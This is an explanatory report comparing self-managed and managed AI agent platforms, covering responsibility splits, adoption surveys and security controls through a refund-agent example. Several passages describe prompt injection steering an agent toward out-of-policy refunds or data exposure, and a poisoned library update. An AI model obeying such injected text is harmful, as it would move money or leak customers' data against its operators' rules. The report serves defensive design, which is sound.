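# Self-managed and managed AI agents in the cloud: security, control and accountability

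## What an agent framework does, and who runs each part

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps by calling tools, with limited human input. A tool is an ordinary function that the program makes available to the model, such as one that looks up an order or sends an email. The model produces only text, so other software has to run each tool it requests, pass the result back and call the model again until the job is done. *Deep Agents vs LangChain vs LangGraph* (Runkle, 2026) summarizes an agent as a language model "running in a loop, calling tools".

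Developers can write that other software themselves or take much of it from an agent framework, a software library that handles an agent's control flow, state and tool calls. *State of AI Engineering*, by Datadog, which sells monitoring software, defines frameworks in nearly the same way and counts 35 products as frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI.

A working agent also needs things that a library cannot supply. *AgentCore harness*, part of the documentation of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lists what the agent's loop needs in production: computing power, a sandbox, secure connections to tools, a file system, memory, identity and a way to observe what the agent does. An organisation that runs agents in the cloud must either install, secure and update all of this itself or pay a provider to do part of the work.

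The terms "framework" and "runtime" have no settled meanings. LangChain, the company that makes LangGraph, calls it both in its *LangGraph overview*, and Chase (2025) conceded in *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses* that the terms had no clear definition. The older sense of "runtime", the environment in which an agent's code and tools execute, is the useful one for describing who operates each part.

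### One refund, step by step

For example, an online shop's developers might use LangGraph to write an agent that handles refund requests. They package the agent in a container, which bundles a program with the libraries it needs. The container runs on a cluster of machines that the shop rents from a cloud company. The agent calls a hosted model, a language model that a provider runs and the shop reaches over the network. The agent also reads the shop's customer database and issues refunds through a payment service.

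A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The message reaches the container, which is the agent's runtime, and the framework starts a run. In LangGraph, developers define an agent as a graph of steps, and LangChain presents the ability to mix fixed and model-driven steps as one of the library's main strengths. The shop uses both kinds of step. The model reads the complaint and compares it with the returns policy. Plain code requires a person to approve any refund above $50 and takes the amount from the order record, so a persuasive message cannot bypass the limit.

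Next the framework sends the hosted model the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message and a list of the available tools. The container must include a credential, here a secret key, to show the model provider that it is allowed to make this call. The model returns a request to look up the order.

The lookup goes through an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification lets a server offer tools for the model to call, resources (data to read) and prompts (message templates). Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026), an agent's software may query a server's capabilities before sending any other request. The shop's server has one tool, which returns an order by its number. The server logs in to the customer database with its own credential,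 and the shop decides which tables that account can read or change.

When the order record comes back, the framework adds it to the model's input for the next call. Some of that input was written by outsiders, such as the complaint, a delivery note or a name field that the customer filled in. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that makes it follow an outsider's instructions, such as a complaint that steers the model towards a refund outside the shop's policy. The shop can defend against this with guardrails, which are filters or rules that check an agent's inputs, outputs or actions. One might screen incoming messages, and another might block any refund larger than the original payment.

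The model now proposes a refund of $60, and the fixed rule stops the run until a manager approves. LangChain's *Interrupts* explains that LangGraph saves the state of the run and waits, indefinitely if necessary, until someone resumes it under the same identifier. LangChain's *Persistence* describes two kinds of memory. "Checkpointers" hold the state of a single conversation, including a paused run like this one, while "stores" hold facts that should outlast the conversation, such as a customer's preferred language. Both need somewhere to keep their data. A checkpointer that uses the machine's working memory loses everything when the program restarts, so a shop whose managers approve refunds the next morning needs a database.

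LangChain warns that when an agent resumes after a pause, the interrupted step starts again from its beginning, so any code before the pause runs a second time. Repeating an order lookup does no harm, but a payment could be made twice, so a careful developer puts it in a separate, later step.

The connection can still fail after the payment service has acted but before the agent has recorded the result. Stripe, a large payment company, describes the usual remedy in *Idempotent requests*. The caller attaches a unique key to the request, and a retry with the same key does not perform the operation twice. The shop's code must create and save this key in an earlier step so that every retry uses the same one. In version 1 of its interface, Stripe can delete keys once they are 24 hours old, and it treats a retry with a deleted key as a new request. Stripe also returns an error if the shop tries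 to refund a charge it has already refunded. Calling the payment service requires another credential, which can be used to move money.

Finally, if the logs show only that the container ran without errors, the shop can't tell why the customer got $60. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), calls for logs of the agent's identity and session, each tool call with its parameters, the model's reasoning where available, messages between agents, human overrides and attempts to cross a boundary. For the kettle, the logs would include the lookup, the proposed amount, the manager's approval and the payment call, all under one identifier.

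Any of these pieces may contain a flaw. A publicly known flaw usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which serves as a shared identifier, and often a CVSS score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10. Such a flaw in LangGraph, the MCP server or the container's operating system matters to the shop as long as its agent runs on the affected version. Who has to replace that version depends on how the shop runs the agent.

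### Three arrangements

The shop as described so far has a self-managed agent, meaning that the organisation that uses the agent also installs, configures and updates its software, on its own or rented machines. LangChain's *Deploy to self-hosted* shows how much work this involves, even for a customer that buys a packaged server to run its LangGraph agents. The vendor ships container images, installation files and a licence. The customer provides the cluster, two databases, the networking and the monitoring, and manages the runtime, the release process, upgrades, scaling and backups. A shop that uses only the free library has the same duties and writes more of the server itself. LangChain also describes a hybrid in which the customer runs the agent servers but may send their traces, the step-by-step records of each run, to LangChain's cloud, so that a provider holds the logs of a self-managed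 agent.

The shop could instead keep its LangGraph code and run it on a managed agent platform, a service on which a provider operates the software that runs agents. Several of these platforms accept customers' own code. AWS's *AgentCore harness vs. Runtime* explains that customers of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime bring code written in any framework and AWS supplies isolation, scaling, sessions and login checks, but "the orchestration loop is yours". LangChain's *Deploy to Cloud* describes a similar service for LangGraph agents. The customer pushes code to a repository, and LangChain builds it, runs it and operates the databases behind it.

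Even in this managed arrangement, the shop does some of the patching. In AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, AWS commits to patching the kernel, the core of the operating system, in every case. If the shop uploads bare code, AWS also patches the language runtime (Python, say) until that version reaches the end of its support. If the shop uploads a container, the shop must rebuild it regularly on an up-to-date base image. AWS warns that a security patch can break code that relied on the old, insecure behaviour, and directs customers who cannot accept that risk to containers, where they patch the language runtime themselves. In either case, the shop must patch LangGraph, which is one of the agent's dependencies.

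The remaining option is to define the agent on the platform and write no loop. AWS's *AgentCore harness in now generally available* (2026) announced a service of this kind in June. The customer specifies the agent's model, tools, skills and instructions in a configuration, and AWS assembles the loop and runs it on its own framework. The refund agent could not move there unchanged, because AWS lists a choice of framework and graph-style workflows as unsupported. The developers would have to express the $50 rule in another form, perhaps as a policy on the payment tool. AWS's *Security and access controls* describes policies that permit or refuse a tool call based on the caller and the arguments.

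The table sets the duties side by side. The two managed columns follow AWS's division, and other providers may draw the lines elsewhere.

| Duty | Framework the shop runs itself | Shop's framework code in a managed runtime | Agent defined and run on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the operating system | Shop, except for any part that the cluster rental includes | Provider for the kernel; shop for its own container image | Provider; shop for any container it brings |
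| Patch the framework and libraries | Shop | Shop | Provider for the agent loop; shop for code it adds |
| Configure | Shop, from databases to network rules | Provider for servers and isolation; shop for the agent and network rules | Provider for servers, isolation and the loop; shop for model, tools, instructions and network rules |
| Grant access | Shop | Shop | Shop |
| Keep logs | Shop collects and stores them | Provider supplies logging services; shop switches them on and records the agent's own steps | Provider traces the agent's steps; shop decides how long to keep the records and reviews them |
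| Guard against prompt injection | Shop | Shop | Shop |

### What stays with the customer

The shop appears in every column of some rows because of a rule older than AI agents, which cloud companies call shared responsibility. Microsoft explains that an organisation with its own data centre is responsible for everything in it, and that some of those duties pass to the provider when the organisation moves to the cloud. AWS makes the provider responsible for security "of the cloud", meaning the infrastructure, and the customer responsible for security "in the cloud", which varies with the service. Microsoft applies the same rule to AI, and the customer's duties depend on whether it rents machines, builds on a platform or buys a finished application. Even with a finished application, Microsoft holds customers responsible for managing how their own organisation uses AI.

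CoSAI divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Under plain machine rental, the customer owns its side of all five. On an agent platform, the customer still owns business and usage outright but shares the other four. This division is too coarse to show the shop who updates a particular library, and shared layers fit poorly with the framework's own principle that each component should have exactly one accountable party. To satisfy that principle, the shop has to assign the components within each layer one at a time, much as the table above does.

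CoSAI divides responsibility for one incident, in which a prompt injection gets past the guardrails of a customer-service chatbot and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for the isolation that keeps the damage from spreading. The application developer is responsible for the guardrails, input checks and data access limits that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and having an incident plan. The online shop is both developer and deployer, so it has two of the four sets of responsibilities.

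Moving to a platform-defined agent would shift only some of the developer's work to the provider. AWS takes on the code of the loop and checks that each incoming request has a valid structure. The customer is still responsible for validating input and preventing prompt injection, and the service "does not inspect the meaning of prompts". The service also does not examine skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that the agent loads, so the customer has to make sure that they come from a trusted source. The agent acts under a role that the customer owns. If the shop gives that role permission to refund any order, the agent can refund any order. Anyone who passes the login check can reach whatever tools the customer has connected.

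The refund agent calls a hosted model in all three arrangements, but this does not change who runs the rest of the agent. The model's provider looks after the model, not the agent built on it. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* makes AWS responsible for incidents in its hosted-model service and leaves customers to respond on their own side. If an intruder copies the payment key out of the shop's container, the model provider has nothing to repair. *Agent Builders Guide 2026* (Lieten, 2026) likewise notes that a team starting from a bare model interface has to build the conversation storage, tool coordination, tracing and guardrails around it.

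Conversely, an agent that runs wholly on Amazon's platform can call a model from OpenAI or Google, according to AWS, so one company may operate the agent and another the model. Who must patch the shop's refund agent depends on where the loop runs and who maintains its code.

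## How common self-managed frameworks are, and the case for them

Scans of company cloud accounts find self-managed agent software in a large share of organisations, and more often than the one managed agent service in the same data. This doesn't show that most agents in the cloud are self-managed. None of the main surveys published in 2026 counts agents by who operates them, so anyone who makes that claim has to infer it from how many organisations have a certain package installed or how many people say they use a certain product.

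### What the scans count

The largest dataset comes from Wiz, which sells cloud security software. For *State of AI in the Cloud 2026*, Wiz Research (2026) analysed hundreds of thousands of cloud environments during 2025, using configuration data and an inventory of the AI components it could detect. At least 57% of organisations had some self-hosted agent technology, which Wiz describes as largely absent from production a year earlier. LangGraph, OpenAI's agent library and Google's Agent Development Kit all had meaningful use, alongside many smaller and home-made alternatives, and no framework dominated.

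In the same data, at least 81% of organisations used managed AI services. Comparing this with the 57% figure doesn't show that managed agents are more common, because a managed AI service can be any AI product that a provider runs, including a hosted model. The shop with the self-managed refund agent would count towards both figures. At least 38% of organisations must do so too, since 57% and 81% add up to 138%. Wiz also found that at least 40% of organisations use managed models to support agents or automated workflows. In those cases a provider runs the model, but either the provider or the organisation could run the loop.

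The 57% figure is also uncertain. Wiz's inventory includes coding agents, and Wiz lists automating development tasks among the most common uses of agent frameworks, so some of what it found may be programmers' tools and not agents that serve customers or staff. Some organisations may also have the software without having chosen it. At least 63% had self-hosted models, and 68% of those had acquired at least some of them inside third-party software. For 18% this was the only source. Wiz gives no such breakdown for agents, but a framework can also arrive as a dependency of another product. Wiz's web page for the report (2026) gives the share with self-hosted models as 90%, but in the report itself 90% is the share with self-hosted AI software of any kind. Wiz calls its adoption figures "lower-bound estimates" for the environments it observes and warns against reading them as worldwide adoption.

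Orca Security, a rival security firm, did count a managed agent service in its *2026 State of AI Security Report*, which used data collected from the production environments of more than 1,200 customer organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Orca found that 51.5% had adopted AI to build custom applications, and that 56.2% of "AI adopters" had deployed an agent framework. It also found 786 agents on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed AWS service, across 8% of organisations.

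These percentages are shares of different groups. If the AI adopters are the 51.5% that build with AI, about 29% of all organisations (0.562 × 0.515) use frameworks. The base for Orca's 8% is less clear. Orca reports an average of roughly 15 agents per Bedrock-using organisation, but 786 agents across 8% of 1,200 organisations would average only about 8 each. The reported average fits much better if the 8% is a share of AI adopters.

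| | If the 8% refers to all organisations | If the 8% refers to AI adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with Bedrock agents | about 96 | about 49 |
| Bedrock agents per organisation | about 8 | about 16 |
| Bedrock agents, share of all organisations | 8% | about 4% |
| Agent frameworks, share of all organisations | about 29% | about 29% |

Frameworks are more common than managed agents on both readings, by a factor of between three and a half and seven. However, Orca's summary describes adopters as running frameworks "including 786 Bedrock agents", so the 56.2% may include the Bedrock customers. Even if none of those customers had another framework, removing them would leave at least 21% of all organisations with a framework.

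Orca is also inconsistent about LangGraph's share, giving it as 25% of organisations in one place and 25% of AI adopters in another. The share of organisations fits Orca's other numbers better. Orca ranks Microsoft's AutoGen second, at 3%. If the LangGraph and AutoGen figures are shares of adopters, 28 percentage points of the 56.2% must come from frameworks that are each rarer than AutoGen, which would take about ten frameworks with no overlap in users. If they are shares of all organisations, LangGraph and AutoGen account for nearly all of the 29%.

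The comparison is still between all frameworks and a single managed service, Bedrock. Orca reports that 19.5% of all organisations and 31% of AWS customers use SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service, which implies that about 63% of its sample uses AWS. The rest could not have been counted as Bedrock users, and Orca gives no equivalent figure for agents on Microsoft's or Google's platforms.

Datadog found frameworks at a smaller share of organisations than Orca did, but that share was growing quickly. It rose from just over 9% in early 2025 to almost 18% at the start of 2026, and the pattern was the same for start-ups, mid-sized firms and large enterprises. Datadog looks for frameworks among the dependencies of services that customers have connected to its performance monitoring, so it misses agents outside that monitoring. It also cautions that its customers tend to use cloud services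 more than companies in general do. The gap between Datadog's 18% and Orca's 56% is probably due largely to their different denominators. As a share of all organisations, Orca's figure, measured some months later, is 29%, which is fairly close to Datadog's.

Datadog's list of frameworks includes AWS Bedrock Agents, so its figure does not cover only self-managed frameworks either. Searching for packages can also misclassify agents. It can count LangGraph code as self-managed even when the code runs on a provider's managed runtime, and it can miss self-managed agents whose developers wrote the agent loop themselves instead of using a framework. An installed package may also be left over from an unfinished trial, and Orca concedes that its package data includes some "incidental enterprise adoption".

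All three firms also count organisations, so a bank with one forgotten LangGraph experiment and forty agents on a managed platform would add one to the self-managed count and one to the managed count. Orca's 786 is the only count of agents in the three reports, and it covers only managed agents.

### What developers and buyers report

The scans miss home-made agents, and there may be many of them. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and surveyed 306 practitioners, between April and November 2025. They based their main results on the 86 survey responses that described a production or pilot system. About 61% of these systems used a framework, most often LangChain or LangGraph. In the interviews, by contrast, 17 of the 20 teams had written their own agent software with direct calls to a model,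 and only 3 used an external framework. Two teams had moved from a framework to custom code for production.

Differences between the two samples could explain this. The researchers started their interviews with large technology companies in their professional network and expanded from there, which favours teams with strong engineers. They distributed the survey through a conference, a meetup, an online course and social media, where people learning the popular frameworks are easy to find.

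The survey result also probably rests on few answers, since every question was optional. The Decoder's *Corporate AI agents use simple workflows with human oversight* reproduced the breakdown from an earlier version of the paper: 39.3% used no framework, 25% LangChain or LangGraph, 17.9% some other framework, 10.7% CrewAI, and 3.6% each LlamaIndex and OpenAI's Swarm. These percentages all match whole numbers of answers out of 28, so 28 is the most likely total, with 17 reporting a framework. Pan and colleagues advise readers to treat their findings as qualitative evidence rather than "fixed prevalence estimates".

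The interviews are decent evidence that capable early adopters usually maintained their own agent software in 2025. Writing one's own loop doesn't always mean self-management, though, because a team could run its custom code on a managed runtime.

Buyers in 2026 describe a more mixed picture. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reported on a survey of 107 enterprises by the technology news site VentureBeat. Of these, 70% used Microsoft's AI Foundry or Copilot Studio, 68% used OpenAI's Agents SDK and 47% used Anthropic's Claude Platform. Only 22% ran custom in-house orchestration. The median enterprise used three such products at once. By the end of 2026, 53% expected to control agents mainly through a hybrid, 14% through a provider-managed service and 13% through an in-house system.

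This is the best evidence that self-management is not the norm, at least among larger buyers, but it is ambiguous. OpenAI's Agents SDK is a library that Datadog counts as a framework, and a company can run it on its own servers, so the 68% could count as either self-managed or managed use. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* (2026), a survey by a company that sells models and agent tools, 47% of organisations combined off-the-shelf agents with custom components, 21% relied entirely on pre-built agents and 20% built their own.

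Self-managed agent software is therefore common, and teams building agents in 2025 often started with it. Many organisations use both self-managed and managed agents, and nobody has shown which kind is more common in the cloud.

### Why teams run their own

Timing decided the choice for some teams. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* survey of 1,340 people in late 2025, 57% said their organisation had agents in production, up from 51% a year earlier. AWS made its fully managed agent loop generally available only in June 2026. DataRobot's *Unmet AI Needs* (2026), a survey of 413 AI leaders and practitioners by a company that sells an agent platform, reports an average of 7.3 months from idea to production. At that pace, an agent that went live on the day of AWS's release would have begun around November 2025.

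These teams also already had infrastructure that could run an agent. Docker, which makes software for building and running containers, surveyed developers, operations engineers and technical leaders. *The State of Agentic AI Report*, which presents the results, reports that 94% of organisations use containers for agents, and that 98% build and deploy agents largely or mostly as they do their other cloud software. A company that already ran dozens of containers could run a self-managed agent in one more. Moving away would take work that these teams can avoid for now by staying put, but their early start does not prove that the arrangement is still the right one.

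Engineers who defend self-managed agents on their merits tend to cite control over the agent's logic first. Flexibility was one of three reasons that teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues gave for writing custom code. Their agents had to fit closely with internal systems and data pipelines, and third-party frameworks were too rigid for this. One team needed different orchestration for each client's environment. Another reason was simplicity, since the basic agent loop is short enough to write directly.

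The same interviews show why control matters for safety as well as convenience. In 16 of the 20 cases, the developers had laid out the sequence of steps in advance. One insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and the model makes its own decisions only within each step. The refund agent's $50 rule works the same way. A team that moved to AWS's fully managed loop would have to rebuild any such safeguard. This is a good argument against handing over the loop, but a much weaker one against a managed runtime, which runs the customer's own code.

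A team that owns the loop can also send each step to whichever model does it best or most cheaply, and can decide when to change models. More than 70% of the organisations in Datadog's data use three or more models. Developers tune their prompts and tests to a particular model's behaviour, and Pan and colleagues found that an upgrade can break a working agent. One team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason.

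But managed platforms that offer other companies' models have weakened this argument too. A team that owns its agent loop still loses access to a hosted model when the provider retires it, unless the team can run the model itself. About a third of the organisations in LangChain's survey were investing in the ability to run models themselves.

Some organisations cannot use an agent service in a provider's cloud, however good its controls, because a law or contract forbids records from leaving their own machines. In DataRobot's survey, 64% of respondents said they must build and deploy agents on their own premises, and 78% said they would deploy some in air-gapped environments, which have no connection to outside networks. These figures surely overstate the general need, because nearly half the respondents worked in financial services or insurance and DataRobot sells software for such environments.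 In Docker's broader but technically minded sample, 40% ran agents on their own premises.

A self-managed agent also keeps less data in-house than its owner may expect, because it sends a hosted model whatever it needs the model to read. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models, and one that handled medical records relied on a contract that stops the model provider from training on them. Orca Security makes a similar point about embedding models, which turn documents into numbers so that an agent can search them by meaning. The most popular ones in its data are hosted OpenAI models, so an engineer who picks one is choosing, perhaps without realising it, to have a third party process the company's documents. Data location is a conclusive argument for self-managing only for organisations that also run the model themselves, or whose rules permit the model call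 but little else.

People cite the evidence on cost with more confidence than it warrants. The frameworks themselves can be free. *Agentic Framework Solutions*, an online guide, lists LangGraph and CrewAI as open source under the permissive MIT licence. DataRobot reports that 95% of users of the largest cloud providers have concerns about those providers' support for agents, and that 62% of this group named high costs or surprise bills. Owning the whole stack can save money at high volume. One team in *Measuring Agents in Production* fine-tuned an open model for infrastructure maintenance and ran it on processors the company already had, because a hosted model would have cost too much.

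Other interviewed teams, though, called running costs negligible compared with the price of the experts whose time the agent saved. Plumb reports that only 4% of the enterprises in VentureBeat's survey named total cost of ownership as a leading consideration when choosing a platform. Much of the cost is also the same whether an agent is self-managed or managed. DataRobot's respondents were most often surprised by the price of tokens, the units of text by which providers charge for model use, and teams whose self-managed agents call a hosted model pay for tokens too. The cost of labour for maintenance and debugging surprised 39% of respondents, and teams that manage their own agents do more of that work in-house.

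Open code lets developers trace and fix faults themselves. When the refund agent looks up the same order three times, the shop's developers can follow the run through LangGraph's source, find the line responsible and fix it that afternoon. If the provider ran the loop, they could only read the traces and file a support ticket. Plumb reports that when choosing a platform, 22% of enterprises worried most about limited visibility, and 37% about limits on security and permissions.

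Engineers who can read a framework's code may still not understand what it does. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, warns that frameworks add steps and paths that engineers did not write. A single import can bring in retries, branches and extra tool calls, which can raise costs and make failures hard to reproduce. Datadog recommends recording what the agent does and replacing wasteful framework logic with custom code. A public licence also does not satisfy every security department, and the third reason that Pan and colleagues heard for custom code was that company policy prohibited certain external libraries.

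Freedom from lock-in may be the most popular argument for self-managed frameworks. In Docker's survey, 76% worried about depending on a vendor. DataRobot found that 37% had a vendor that blocks portability and 39% had long contracts that made it harder to change tools. Both companies sell portability, so the size of these figures calls for some caution. However, VentureBeat's survey lends the concern support, since about two-thirds of the enterprises in it intended to change agent platforms within a year. A company could move an agent in its own container to another cloud without changing the code, but it would still have to recreate the databases, network rules and credentials around it.

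Teams that manage their own agents still face some lock-in. LangGraph code does not run on CrewAI, so a team that outgrows its framework has to migrate. Running its own agent loop also does little to reduce a team's dependence on model providers, which were the most common lock-in concern in Docker's survey at 42%, just ahead of cloud companies at 41%.

### What a well-run setup looks like

All these arguments depend on the organisation running its agents competently. For the refund agent, the shop would start by isolating the agent and the MCP server in separate containers, each under an account without administrator rights and with a file system that is read-only except for a scratch folder. An intruder who takes over the agent then does not automatically get the database credential, which only the MCP server holds. Orca Security recommends isolating agents to limit the damage if a prompt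 injection succeeds. Ordinary containers share the host machine's kernel, so an agent that runs code written by a model needs a stronger barrier, such as a small virtual machine for each task.

Next, the shop pins its dependencies. A lock file records the exact version and checksum of every library in the container, including LangGraph's own dependencies, and the build fails if a downloaded file does not match. The shop then deploys the same image it tested and keeps the previous one available in case the new one has problems. Pinning also gives some protection against poisoned updates. Orca describes a malicious version of LiteLLM, a library for calling different models, that appeared on Python's public package index in 2026 and ran as soon as Python started. A build pinned to an earlier version would not have fetched it. Pinning also holds back good updates, so someone has to review new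 versions and rebuild on a schedule.

The shop then sets network rules. The agent's container can reach nothing by default, so the shop permits the few destinations it needs: the hosted model, the MCP server, the database that stores paused runs, the log collector and the refund service. Wiz Research describes a dangerous combination in an agent, known as the "lethal trifecta": access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. The refund agent cannot avoid the first two, since it has to read orders and complaints. Network rules restrict the third but do not eliminate it, because the agent still writes replies to customers, and a reply can include another customer's address. The shop therefore also limits each run's lookups to the requesting customer's orders.

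*Measuring Agents in Production* describes teams that used several such controls to limit what their agents could do. One team's agent for diagnosing system failures could write reports for engineers but could not change the systems. The same team put a simplified interface between the agent and production to hide the underlying details from the agent. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it. Others let agents make changes only in a sandbox, where fixed checks ran before anything reached production.

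The shop can adopt most of this. Its MCP server gets an account that can only read orders. The payment key stays in a managed secret store, and only a small refund service, which also enforces the refund limits, can fetch it. The agent can request a refund but never holds a credential that moves money.

The shop also needs to limit how much an agent can do in one run. Datadog advises teams to cap the number of model calls or tokens and stop the loop when it reaches the cap. Without a cap, an agent that hits an error may keep retrying until it uses up capacity shared with other services. A fifth of the enterprises in VentureBeat's survey could not stop a runaway agent's spending as it happened and relied on logs afterwards.

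Each piece of this exists in some real deployment, but the number of organisations that have all of it is unknown. Orca's figures on unpatched packages, default settings and exposed keys suggest that many are not close.

### Who would do the work

Many organisations lack the staff for this. In Docker's survey, 32% said a lack of skilled staff was a barrier to wider use of agents, 48% said their main difficulty was the complexity of coordinating many components, and 37% considered orchestration frameworks too brittle or immature for production. Docker sampled technical practitioners at the leading edge, so the shortage is probably worse elsewhere. In DataRobot's survey, 73% said they spent too much time on infrastructure. That complaint is not specific to self-management, since many respondents used the big cloud providers, and respondents had to fit together more than 12 parts on average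 in their set of agent tools.

A related objection is that a team with the skill to lock down its containers may still spend its time improving the agent's answers instead. The practitioners Pan and colleagues interviewed put quality and correctness ahead of security, and tended to think that security follows from sensible design, such as read-only access. That can be true of a narrow internal agent, but 69% of the deployed agents in the study's survey retrieved confidential data, and 40% served mainly external customers.

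Defenders of self-management can reply that most of the work is not new. If 98% of organisations deploy agents much as they deploy everything else, they already employ people to rebuild images, maintain network rules and answer alerts at night, and the agent adds to those people's existing work. Many agents are also simple programs. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. A managed platform would still leave the customer with some of this work.

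The reply is sound for organisations that have such a team. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, looked at banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers and found that getting agents into production often depended on earlier work to clean up data, document processes and improve internal software. Lorica adds that most of the published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. Companies that skipped this preparation would have to do it while building their agents.

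Self-management is harder to justify for small firms. Nearly half of LangChain's respondents worked in organisations with fewer than 100 people, and half of those organisations had agents in production, so roughly a quarter of the whole sample came from small organisations with live agents. LangChain does not report how many of these organisations run their own agents. A bank that already operates hundreds of containers can add the refund agent to its existing on-call rota. An online shop with five developers, none of whom is on call at the weekend, would have to look after a server, two databases and a payment credential to gain control over the agent loop that it may never use.

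## The case for managed agent platforms, and how their controls work

For a company with five developers, the best argument for a managed platform is that someone else is on call. AWS takes responsibility for AgentCore Runtime's availability, the isolation between customers and the underlying network. One specialist team, which no small firm could afford to employ alone, does this work for every customer, and when it fixes a fault in the isolation layer, everyone gets the fix.

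Large providers can also pay for independent audits. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* record that in June 2026 the service came into scope for AWS's SOC reports, in which an independent auditor examines a provider's controls. The shop could show the report to an insurer that asks how it protects customer data, though the report covers only AWS's controls.

### Ready-made controls, outside the agent

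Providers also sell controls that each customer would otherwise have to build. Microsoft (2026) argues that isolation, identity and governance are now harder than writing the agent. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) makes much the same case.

Microsoft compares its service with "traditional compute", on which several sessions share a container and agents share a service account. A competent team would already do better by giving the agent and the MCP server separate containers and accounts, as in the well-run setup described earlier. That setup still runs every customer's refund conversation in the same container, however, and few small teams would build finer isolation by hand.

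The evidence that managed platforms save time is thin. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*, the launch post for its service, promises that users will reach production ten times faster and quotes a customer whose integration took weeks instead of months. Anthropic chose whom to quote, so the post shows that fast projects exist but not how common they are.

A more substantial argument is that security checks should sit between the agent and its tools. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, by two AWS scientists, advises builders to treat the language model as untrusted because models do not reliably distinguish commands from data. A prompt injection can override a rule in the model's instructions. A rule in the agent's or tool's code is harder to bypass, but such rules are hard to audit when they are scattered across many tools. The paper therefore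 recommends a single checkpoint that the model cannot get around and that a security team can inspect without reading application code.

The value of this depends on how many agents a company has. The shop has one agent and one tool that moves money, and its refund service already enforces limits outside the agent. A bank with forty agents, each with checks written by a different team, would gain much more.

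AWS is less convincing when it says that fixed workflows, used as the only safeguard, defeat the purpose of using a language model. Most of the working agents that Pan and colleagues examined follow steps that developers set in advance, and their owners evidently find them useful. AWS's other objection, that people who must approve everything get tired and approve carelessly, is harder to dismiss.

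### The refund agent on AgentCore

The refund agent would use four of the services in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. Runtime runs its code, Identity manages its credentials, Gateway forwards its tool calls, and Policy allows or blocks each call. The shop keeps its LangGraph code in the same container as before and registers the order lookup and its refund service as tools behind the gateway.

The customer with the broken kettle logs in and sends the complaint. The shop's website forwards it to Runtime with a session identifier and a JSON Web Token, a signed statement of who the user is. AWS recommends these tokens for production because its service checks their issuer, signature and expiry date. The website could more simply send a user ID as plain text, but the service would accept it without checking it against any login system.

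Runtime then starts a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own processor share, memory and files, for this session alone. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, AWS deletes the machine and clears its memory when the session's computing time ends. The next customer's run therefore cannot find this customer's address in a leftover file. Because each session has its own machine, an intruder who takes over the kettle run cannot use it to enter someone else's.

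However, AWS does not check which user a session belongs to. If a bug in the shop's website gives two customers the same session identifier, both reach the same machine and conversation. Any code inside the machine can also request the credentials of the role the agent runs under. The microVM therefore protects other sessions from an intruder, but not the databases and services that the role can reach.

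By default, the microVM stops after 15 idle minutes, or after eight hours even if it is still active. If a manager approves the $60 refund the next morning, Runtime starts a new microVM under the old session identifier, so the shop still has to store the paused run in a database or another AWS storage service.

#### Credentials and the tool gateway

The agent next needs to prove its identity to the order system. AWS automatically creates an identity for an agent deployed on Runtime, whereas the operator of a self-hosted agent has to create one by hand. Credentials for other services go into a "token vault". AWS says the vault releases each credential only to the combination of agent and user that originally obtained it, so a different agent in the same company cannot use it.

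An agent on the AWS runtime documented in *microVMs* can act with either the user's authority or its own. The shop could use both. For the order lookup, the agent would act on behalf of the kettle's buyer, so the order system itself would reject a request for anyone else's order. For the refund, it would act as the shop's agent, since customers aren't allowed to issue their own refunds. The Stripe key would stay inside the refund service.

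According to AWS, since July 2026 an agent can also log in to other systems without a shared secret. It presents a short signed statement, and the private key that signs it never leaves AWS's key management service, so an intruder in the container cannot copy the key. But the intruder may not need it, because an agent that follows injected instructions is already using a valid credential.

The agent first requests a list of tools from the gateway. Before the list reaches the model, AWS removes any tool that the current rules would always refuse. The agent then looks up the order and, after the manager approves, asks the gateway to refund $60.

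The gateway can check only the traffic that passes through it. If the agent's container can also reach the refund service directly, the agent can bypass every gateway rule, so the shop has to configure the refund service to accept calls only from the gateway. AWS also warns that a caller who can reach the agent's runtime directly bypasses any gateway the customer has placed in front of it.

#### The policy check

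Once the shop attaches a set of policies to the gateway, the gateway allows only calls that a policy permits. The policies are short rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed. Each rule permits or forbids a type of call under stated conditions. If any matching rule forbids a call, the gateway blocks it, even if other rules permit it. In a sample policy from AWS, a user named "refund-agent" may process a refund only if the amount is below $500, a condition that the $60 refund for the kettle would meet.

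Because Cedar is restricted to rules without loops or stored state, AWS can translate the rules into mathematical formulas and check them before they take effect. In one AWS example, the check finds that a refund rule can never permit anything because it requires a customer to be both a Gold and a Platinum member. The check also compares old and new versions of a rule. In another example, someone adds a condition to an exception, which seems to tighten the rule but allows an order of 73 limited-edition items that the old version blocked. The check labels the new version "more permissive", but it can't determine whether the shop's $500 limit was sensible.

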